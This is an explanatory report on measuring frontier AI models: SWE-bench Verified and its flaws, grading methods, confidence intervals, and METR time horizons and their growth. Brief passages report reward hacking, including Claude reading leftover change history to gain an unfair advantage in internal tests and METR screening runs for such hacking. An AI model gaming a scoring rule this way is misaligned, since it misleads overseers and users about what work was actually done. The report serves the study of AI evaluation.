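# Long tasks, errors, hallucination and computer use in frontier AI models: what has been measured and what still fails

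## How AI models are tested on tasks, facts and software

Large language models are computer programs that generate text one short fragment (a token) at a time, after training on very large amounts of writing and code. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. People ask language models questions and increasingly give them work, such as fixing software, researching a market or filling in a spreadsheet. Companies, universities and independent testers measure how well the models do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the results.

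Four properties matter when a model works unsupervised: how long a task it can finish, how often and how unpredictably it makes mistakes, how often it states falsehoods as fact, and how well it operates software made for people. To measure any of them, testers give a model tasks and grade its attempts. A single bug fix illustrates most of this process.

### One bug fix, from instruction to grade

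SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether models can repair software. It has 500 tasks, each built from an issue (a bug report or change request) filed against one of 12 open-source Python projects. One task concerns a function that handles login requests in Django, a framework for building websites. The function queried the database even when a request had no username, and the issue was a request to remove that useless query. The human programmer who fixed it added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

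*SWE-bench Verified*, by the research institute Epoch AI, describes how Epoch runs the test. Epoch places a copy of the project, as it stood before the fix, in a sealed computing environment with no network access. The model receives a prompt with the issue text, the available tools, a token budget and an instruction not to modify the project's tests. One tool runs commands, and others view and change files. The model writes some reasoning and a request to use a tool, such as a search for the login function. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads the output and makes its next request, continuing in this way to open the file, edit it and try out the change. Epoch stops a run after 2 million tokens of newly read and written text, a limit that models reach only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

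To grade the model's change, a program applies it to the code and runs two groups of tests that the model never saw, as OpenAI explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group already passed and are run again to check that the change broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

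An agent is a model that runs in a loop like this, taking actions with tools and seeing the results until it stops. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory handling and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together. When Epoch overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 and retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark may therefore differ without either being wrong.

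### Three ways to score, and what each can miss

A program grades the Django task. Programs are cheap and fast, and they give the same verdict every time. They can also check what an agent did, not just what it reports. If an agent says it has booked a flight, a program can check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. But a program checks only what its programmer specified, in the form the programmer expected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. One of several faults was that a grader required 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic's staff fixed the faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

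Grading programs also accept bad work when nobody has written a check for its faults. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) to review 296 AI-written fixes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed the automated tests. Some were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

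Human judges catch such faults, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. METR mixed the AI fixes with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written fixes. METR adjusted for this when it compared their decisions on the AI fixes with the automated grades. In a study without this adjustment, some of the judges' inconsistency will count as model error.

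For essays, research reports and conversations, where many answers can be good, testers often use another model as the judge and give it written criteria. This method handles free-form text and scales far better than human review, but the verdict can change from one run to the next, and the judge can make things up. Anthropic advises checking such graders against human experts and letting them answer "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide. Even then, the judge may accept false statements that its own knowledge doesn't contradict, unless the testers supply the correct answer or the sources.

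### Success rates and their uncertainty

Most benchmark scores are success rates, meaning the share of attempts that meet the scoring rule, usually with one attempt per task. An agent that completes 40 of 50 tasks has a success rate of 80%. Another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure, and a second run on the same tasks might too, because a model's output varies between runs.

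A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole test, would capture the true rate about 95% of the time. A common choice for success rates is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Another agent that completes 42 of the 50 tasks scores 84%, but that difference is too small to show that it is better. With ten times as many tasks, the interval is about a third as wide, so 400 successes in 500 give 76% to 83%.

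METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, can be very uncertain. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too little evidence to set a firm upper limit.

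The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and the grades are correct. If the test machine runs short of memory, a whole batch of attempts may fail together, and the real uncertainty is then larger than the calculated one. Faulty grades are worse, because adding more tasks of the same quality does not remove them.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with many tasks that were vague or unfairly graded. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three reviewers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic describes the best models as climbing from 40% to over 80% on it in a single year. Then the climb slowed: OpenAI gives 74.9% and 80.9% as the top scores at either end of the six months to February 2026. (A chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has 2025 performance close to 100%, but its scale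 is a percentage of the human baseline, the score of people on the same tasks.)

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A real improvement in the models may then raise scores by only a point or two. Saturation can happen below 100%, because some tasks may be impossible to pass.

OpenAI looked for flawed tasks among the 138 that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In the largest group of flawed tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. For example, one task was to change a diagram tool, and its tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`. That name appeared nowhere in the request, so a good solution that used another name failed. Other tests checked for behaviour that the task description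 had left out.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. That is still 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already at 81%.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning used knowledge of a later Django release to guess what the hidden tests would require. This is contamination, meaning that test items or their solutions were in the training data. The projects behind SWE-bench and their fixes are public. To check the extent of the problem, OpenAI used GPT-5 to draw out details of the tasks from three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce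 the human fix or specific wording from the problem statement. Given the task's number and part of its title, GPT-5.2 recalled the login repair described above, including the file, the function and the condition that the programmer had added. OpenAI also found evidence that prior exposure makes success more likely, but did not estimate how many points it adds to the leading models' scores.

Scores can also be misleading because of reward hacking, in which an agent meets the scoring rule without doing the task. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the change history left over from earlier attempts. Epoch deletes everything in a project's history after the date of the issue because it includes the human solution, which an agent could copy. Weak tests make hacking easy, but an unexpected solution is not always a cheat. On a simulated airline-booking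 task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the intended answer, and the grader marked it as a failure.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests could pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). SWE-bench Verified remains useful as a record of the large gains up to 2025, but it is almost useless for ranking the models of late 2026.

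### The models whose scores recur

Most of the results are for models from three companies. OpenAI makes the GPT series and also made o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Anthropic makes Claude, which comes as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest. In 2026 it added the more capable Mythos and Fable. Google makes Gemini.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
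|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | GPT-4 (March 2023), o1 (December 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) | Gemini (first release December 2023) |
| 2025 | GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) |
| January–June 2026 | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Mythos Preview (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (June) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (by April) |
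| July–early December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (after 9 November) | Fable 5.1 (September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (October) |

Fable and Mythos are two names for the same underlying model. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* describes the current pair: Fable has cybersecurity and biology protections and is open to the public, while Mythos is available to approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) covered the first public version on 9 June. A Mythos score may not apply to Fable, at least on tasks that trigger the protections.

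Release dates are also a little imprecise because companies give some models to selected groups before releasing them more widely. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before ordinary customers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Google supplied Gemini 4 Argon to selected security partners in September and opened it to developers in mid-October, CNA reported in *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Two weeks later, Google unveiled Carbon, again giving it first to a group of security specialists, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026).

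Frontier models can be replaced within months. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and GPT-6 Astra two days later, and both had successors before the end of the year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the newer Astra with Fable 5.2.

### Strong on one property, weak on another

Several organisations publish composite scores intended to capture all four properties in one number, but a model can do well on one property and badly on another. For example, a model with a long time horizon can still fail often. At the usual 50% threshold, a model with a 12-hour horizon is expected to fail half of all 12-hour tasks.

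A success rate also does not show how predictable the errors are. Suppose two agents both average 80% on those 50 tasks. One might complete the same 40 every time and always fail the other ten, so its user can learn which tasks not to give it. The other might have an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. It would then succeed three times in a row on a given task only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and its user could not tell in advance which attempts would fail.

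A model that writes code well may still use ordinary software poorly. The bug-fixing agent used only typed commands and text files. In computer use, an agent looks at screenshots and moves a mouse, so it must also find the right button and notice whether the click had any effect.

Models with the same overall score can still differ, perhaps most clearly in how often they hallucinate, or state false or unsupported claims as fact. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reports results from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm that combines many benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had the same index score, but their hallucination rates, by the firm's own measure, were 15% and 54% respectively.

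## What a time horizon is and how it is calculated

A benchmark whose tasks are all similar in difficulty soon becomes saturated. To compare models released many years apart, METR needed a single scale for trivial and very hard tasks, and it chose the time a skilled person takes to complete each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) sets out the method and estimates 50% time horizons ranging from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3.

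### The tasks

The paper uses 170 tasks from three sets, and a program scores all of them.

Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) is a set of 66 single-step tasks that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the test-taker picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. Others involve filling in a missing word of code or doing a simple sum. METR wrote this set because the earliest models score zero on longer tasks. The staff wrote the questions without looking at how models answered them, to avoid favouring any model.

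HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the agent looks up a fact on Wikipedia. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person 9 minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples alone, takes 56 minutes. In an eight-hour task, the agent has to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor.

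RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, each with an eight-hour time limit. In one, the agent is given a language model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) are in the wrong order, and must recover as much of the model's original performance as it can.

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. These were soon too few, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In November it added tasks with far longer estimated times, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

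### Timing people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On HCAST they earned bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others. A SWAA task can take less than two seconds, which is shorter than the delays in that set-up, so METR's own staff did those tasks in a web app with more precise timing. The paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks with no usable human times, the researchers estimated the lengths.

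A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one takes one hour and the other takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Some people take several times as long as others on the same task, and the geometric mean stops the slowest from dominating. In a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors says that ordinary averages would increase the task lengths by about 25%.

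Failed attempts don't count, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. David Rein, another author of the paper, defends this choice in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview. A success shows that someone can do the task in the recorded time, but a failure may show only that the person had never used a particular tool, or got bored. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to abandon a hard task for one they could finish.

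Leaving out failures probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are. When someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, but METR doesn't count it. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the people succeeded. Kwa and colleagues accept that they may therefore be underestimating the models. They also applied their method to the human testers, whose 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR was paying them for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because so many of the failures had to do with pay and patience.

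RE-Bench tasks, by contrast, all count as eight hours long, and an AI agent passes one if it matches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

The resulting task lengths are rough. METR (2026) later estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. If METR lists a task as two hours long based on one person's time, its true length could easily be 40 minutes or six hours.

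Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the testers were a very small and biased sample, drawn from the researchers' own peers. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the hours literally. It matters less for comparing models, because they all face the same tasks. If slower testers had doubled every task length, every model's horizon would have doubled too. But a bias that grew with task length would also distort the comparison, and most of the longer tasks have no human completion times.

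### From test runs to a curve

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task, in a scaffold that let it run Python code and terminal commands. They scored each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks that gave partial marks, the pass mark was a score that represented human performance.

When the researchers used the partial marks directly, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to nearly two hours, about twice the usual estimate. They rejected that version because it is easier to get half marks on most tasks than to match a person on half of them.

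The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is the slope. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/2. The slope determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−b).

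A computer finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, tend to give similar results, so each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. This keeps large families from having too much influence on the fit.

Exam designers use similar curves, but they usually estimate each question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. METR sets a task's difficulty beforehand, based on how long it takes people. The time horizon is therefore in hours and minutes, and a new model's results don't change the horizons of older models.

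The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, which means that

b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4

Solving for t gives

t = h / 2^(ln 4 / b)

For other success rates, 4 is replaced by the corresponding odds, which are 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### Working through Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 METR published a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Aigazine reported a 95% confidence interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours for the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is 13.8 times the 80% horizon, a difference of about 3.79 doublings. Dividing ln 4 (1.386) by 3.79 gives a slope of about 0.37 per doubling of task length.

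METR revised these estimates on 3 March 2026 after finding that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every model's curve a little too shallow. Without the penalty, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The slope is about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The curve still declines gently, from 60% predicted success on six-hour tasks to 40% on 24-hour tasks.

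Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, has a much steeper curve. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's estimates of its time horizon on the original task suite as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. The bottom two rows of this table extend all three curves to higher success rates, for which METR publishes no horizons.

| Success rate | Opus 4.6, first estimate (b ≈ 0.37) | Opus 4.6, revised (b ≈ 0.41) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (b ≈ 0.95) |
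|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours | 12 hours | 55 minutes |
| 80% | 63 minutes | 70 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 9 seconds | 19 seconds | 2 minutes |

The extrapolated rows are unreliable. METR's correction changed the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 by less than a fifth, but it raised the implied 95% horizon by about half and more than doubled the 99% horizon. The older and much weaker model also looks more reliable on very short tasks in the table, which is more likely due to the shape of the curve than to a real advantage.

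METR found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. A logistic curve treats success on such tasks as almost certain, so even a few failures strongly influence the fit and make the curve shallower. No tasks are longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the other end of the curve. To test the effect, METR altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

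Even the published 80% horizon is therefore fairly uncertain. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves can double it, or reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35%. The published curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately, and better results on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. It also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the range that contains the extrapolated 95% horizons.

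Testers would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly, according to the January note for METR. They would also need almost perfect grading, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have, but that is a guess about the trend and gives no figure for any particular model.

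### Common misreadings

A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages, and they need to look up less. A long run also doesn't show that a model has a long horizon, since the agent may be slow or may be doing many small jobs in sequence.

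METR gives the example of 1,000 mathematics problems that take an hour each, which it counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. One person would need 1,000 hours to solve them all, but 1,000 people could take one problem each and finish in an hour, because none of the problems depends on another. A model that solved every problem would have shown that it is very reliable on one-hour tasks, but not that it can do longer ones. Adding people shortens the debugging of a complex system much less, because each fix can reveal new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

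METR's tasks are mostly software work, and horizons in other fields can be very different. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any job that fills an eight-hour day, though people also read the horizon as a measure of how much of the economy AI can take over. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but on visual computer-use tasks they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models of mid-2025 were poor at reading the screen. The January note puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

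Real software jobs are less tidy than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make work "messy", such as a changing environment, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. The average task had 3.2 features and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15, so results on these tasks are weak evidence of how well models would do that kind of work.

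METR's human times come from testers who had little background in each task, much like freelancers or new recruits, rather than from employees who knew the project. To see how much this mattered, METR compared maintainers with outside contractors on a handful of real issues from one of its own code projects. On one issue, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81. Across the issues that both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Three AI models of the time did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The easiest job for the maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. A contractor needed over an hour and a half, and the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts.

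At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. The sample is far too small to give a general conversion rate, but the difference is a good reason not to equate a two-hour horizon with two hours of an experienced employee's work.

A task shorter than a model's horizon is not always safe to hand over to the model. According to the January note, some tasks, especially those where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

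### Why METR uses human time

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that METR could instead have measured difficulty by asking people to rate each task from 1 to 10, counting the years of education it requires, or recording what share of people succeed at it. Rein replied that ratings and success rates would mostly capture how much expertise a task needs, which existing benchmarks already cover. METR wanted a measure that would explain why models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can do, but still often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein argued that among people who already have the right expertise, the time a task takes more closely reflects the number of actions it requires. Rein offered this as an intuition and called the question open.

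Filan objected that a scale based on how long tasks take people who already know how to do them can treat unequal tasks as equal. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes such people a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation may take about as long, but the equation is harder because it requires more knowledge. METR deliberately leaves this kind of difficulty out. Whether it should depends on how much of a barrier knowledge is for a language model, and the test on METR's own code suggests that the barrier is small. The contractors in that test often had to find out what a tool or statistical method was, while the models consistently had this knowledge but had trouble with the wider context of the project.

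Human success rates depend heavily on who takes the test. Filan pointed out that human completion times do too, but Rein thinks the time taken in a successful attempt is still much better evidence than a failure. A task's messiness adds information, but people disagree about which tasks are messy. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program can score them all.

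Human time predicts AI success fairly well. When Kwa and colleagues compared the models' average success with the logarithm of human time, the fit had an R² of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls human time a common currency for very different kinds of tasks, but also gives exceptions. Models fail at some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that take a person moments, and can quickly do other tasks that would take a person an extremely long time. Rein said METR had not tried every alternative and was looking for other task properties that would help explain where models fail.

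## How fast time horizons have grown and how firm the trend is

GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% time horizon of two seconds. In November 2026 METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR has changed its task set twice since it first published the trend in March 2025. The calculated growth rate depends partly on the task set and years used.

### From two seconds to 27 hours

The first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025. Late that year Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its confidence interval extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data. At an 80% success rate the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR derives both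 figures from the same curve, so gains on very long tasks don't necessarily raise the 80% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours (Lee reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours). On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts that model at roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what the tasks could measure. A better model would have solved nearly all the tasks, so METR could not have measured how much better it was.

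November's harder tasks raised that ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the 27-hour figure for tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Newsroom America reported that models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgment.

Joining these figures into one series can give a badly wrong growth rate. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is slightly more than one doubling in nine months, less than half the speed METR reports. But the two figures come from different task sets, and the first could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Such differences matter less over a longer period. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is much closer to METR's rate.

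The record also has gaps, because METR doesn't try to cover every release. Measuring a model takes at least one to two weeks. METR runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, then checks for reward hacking and for runs that were short of tokens. When METR last updated its list, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 had no published time horizons.

### How long a doubling takes

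To find the trend, METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on that scale represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. If horizons double every D days, they grow by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year.

In January 2026, METR compared doubling times under its first and second task sets. The table lists each doubling time, its 95% confidence interval where METR published one, and the yearly growth it implies.

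| Models released | First set (170 tasks) | Second set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223), or 3.6-fold a year | 196 days, or 3.6-fold a year |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211), or 4.6-fold a year | 131 days (107–161), or 6.9-fold a year |
| Since 2024 | 109 days, or 10-fold a year | 89 days, or 17-fold a year |

The two results in the top row agree so closely partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It reused their old horizons in both calculations, and these early points strongly influence a line that starts in 2019.

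With either task set, growth looks faster the later the calculation starts. The doubling time for November 2026 is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slower than the 89 days in the bottom right of the table, but the tasks and models had changed again, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown. The 110-day figure does suggest that the best-known one, 196 days, no longer describes current progress.

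Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration and found one in three measures of AI capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked especially hard on these fields. Programs can check the answers, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test that gives models no external tools, but it could easily have missed a change because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

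Time horizons also grow much more slowly when models cannot reason in writing. One study estimated that these models had a horizon of about three minutes, doubling roughly once a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months would give more than three doublings a year. Much of the recent growth therefore seems to depend on what models do in their written reasoning, such as trying an approach and correcting it, and less on what they can work out without it.

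### How new tasks changed old results

For the second task set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered another 53. Some of the old descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to reward-hack, and some scoring programs had errors. METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these six:

| Model | First set, minutes | Second set, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
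| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Five of the six new estimates lie within the model's old confidence interval, so few of these changes would be remarkable on their own. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes the trend line steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 29 months apart, the old estimates give a 26-fold rise in time horizon, or one doubling every 6.2 months, while the new ones give a 61-fold rise, or one doubling every 4.9 months.

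METR had also switched to different testing software, which could have caused some of the change. It ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and the new software, and each model's horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two. On the old tasks the differences were larger, and two of five models scored significantly better with the old software. METR concluded that most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software.

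METR considers the second set of tasks better overall, but it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The 131-day figure is not simply a correction of the 165-day one, because each is the doubling time on a particular collection of mostly software tasks and would change with a different collection.

The second set of tasks made the horizon estimates for strong models more precise. Increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But people had been timed on only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the 14 before. METR estimated the length of the other 26, and the long tasks largely determine the horizons measured for the newest models.

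The choice of tasks has affected the trend more than the calculation has. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting error that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. Horizons had doubled almost eight times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, so the growth rate hardly changed.

### What errors in the human times can do

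METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even when it comes from one person or an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, reruns the analysis without that assumption.

Random uncertainty in the recorded human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error would matter far more. If the times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which supports the suspicion that METR's method underestimates the length of long tasks.

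Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all the human times equally does not change the slope of the line, and it only slightly shifts the date when models reach a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November rate.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one likely cause: METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. They would finish sooner than a typical tester, making long tasks look too short and the measured horizons of recent models too low. If this halved the horizon of Opus 4.6 but left GPT-4's unchanged, the true doubling time would be about a tenth shorter than the measured one. Errors in the task times that METR's staff estimated could bias the trend in either direction. If the staff guessed twice the true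 length for long tasks, the true doubling time would be longer than measured by a similar amount. Measuring these errors would take more data from METR on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested, and more people timed on long tasks.

Random errors in the human times have another, smaller effect. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalysed more than 65,000 of METR's test runs, estimates that they could make the success curves look roughly 6% to 11% flatter than they are, provided that the recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones. A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon, so this matters more for claims about reliable performance than for the headline trend.

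### A tenfold rise does not always mean the same

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 models solved it. They found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time people need.

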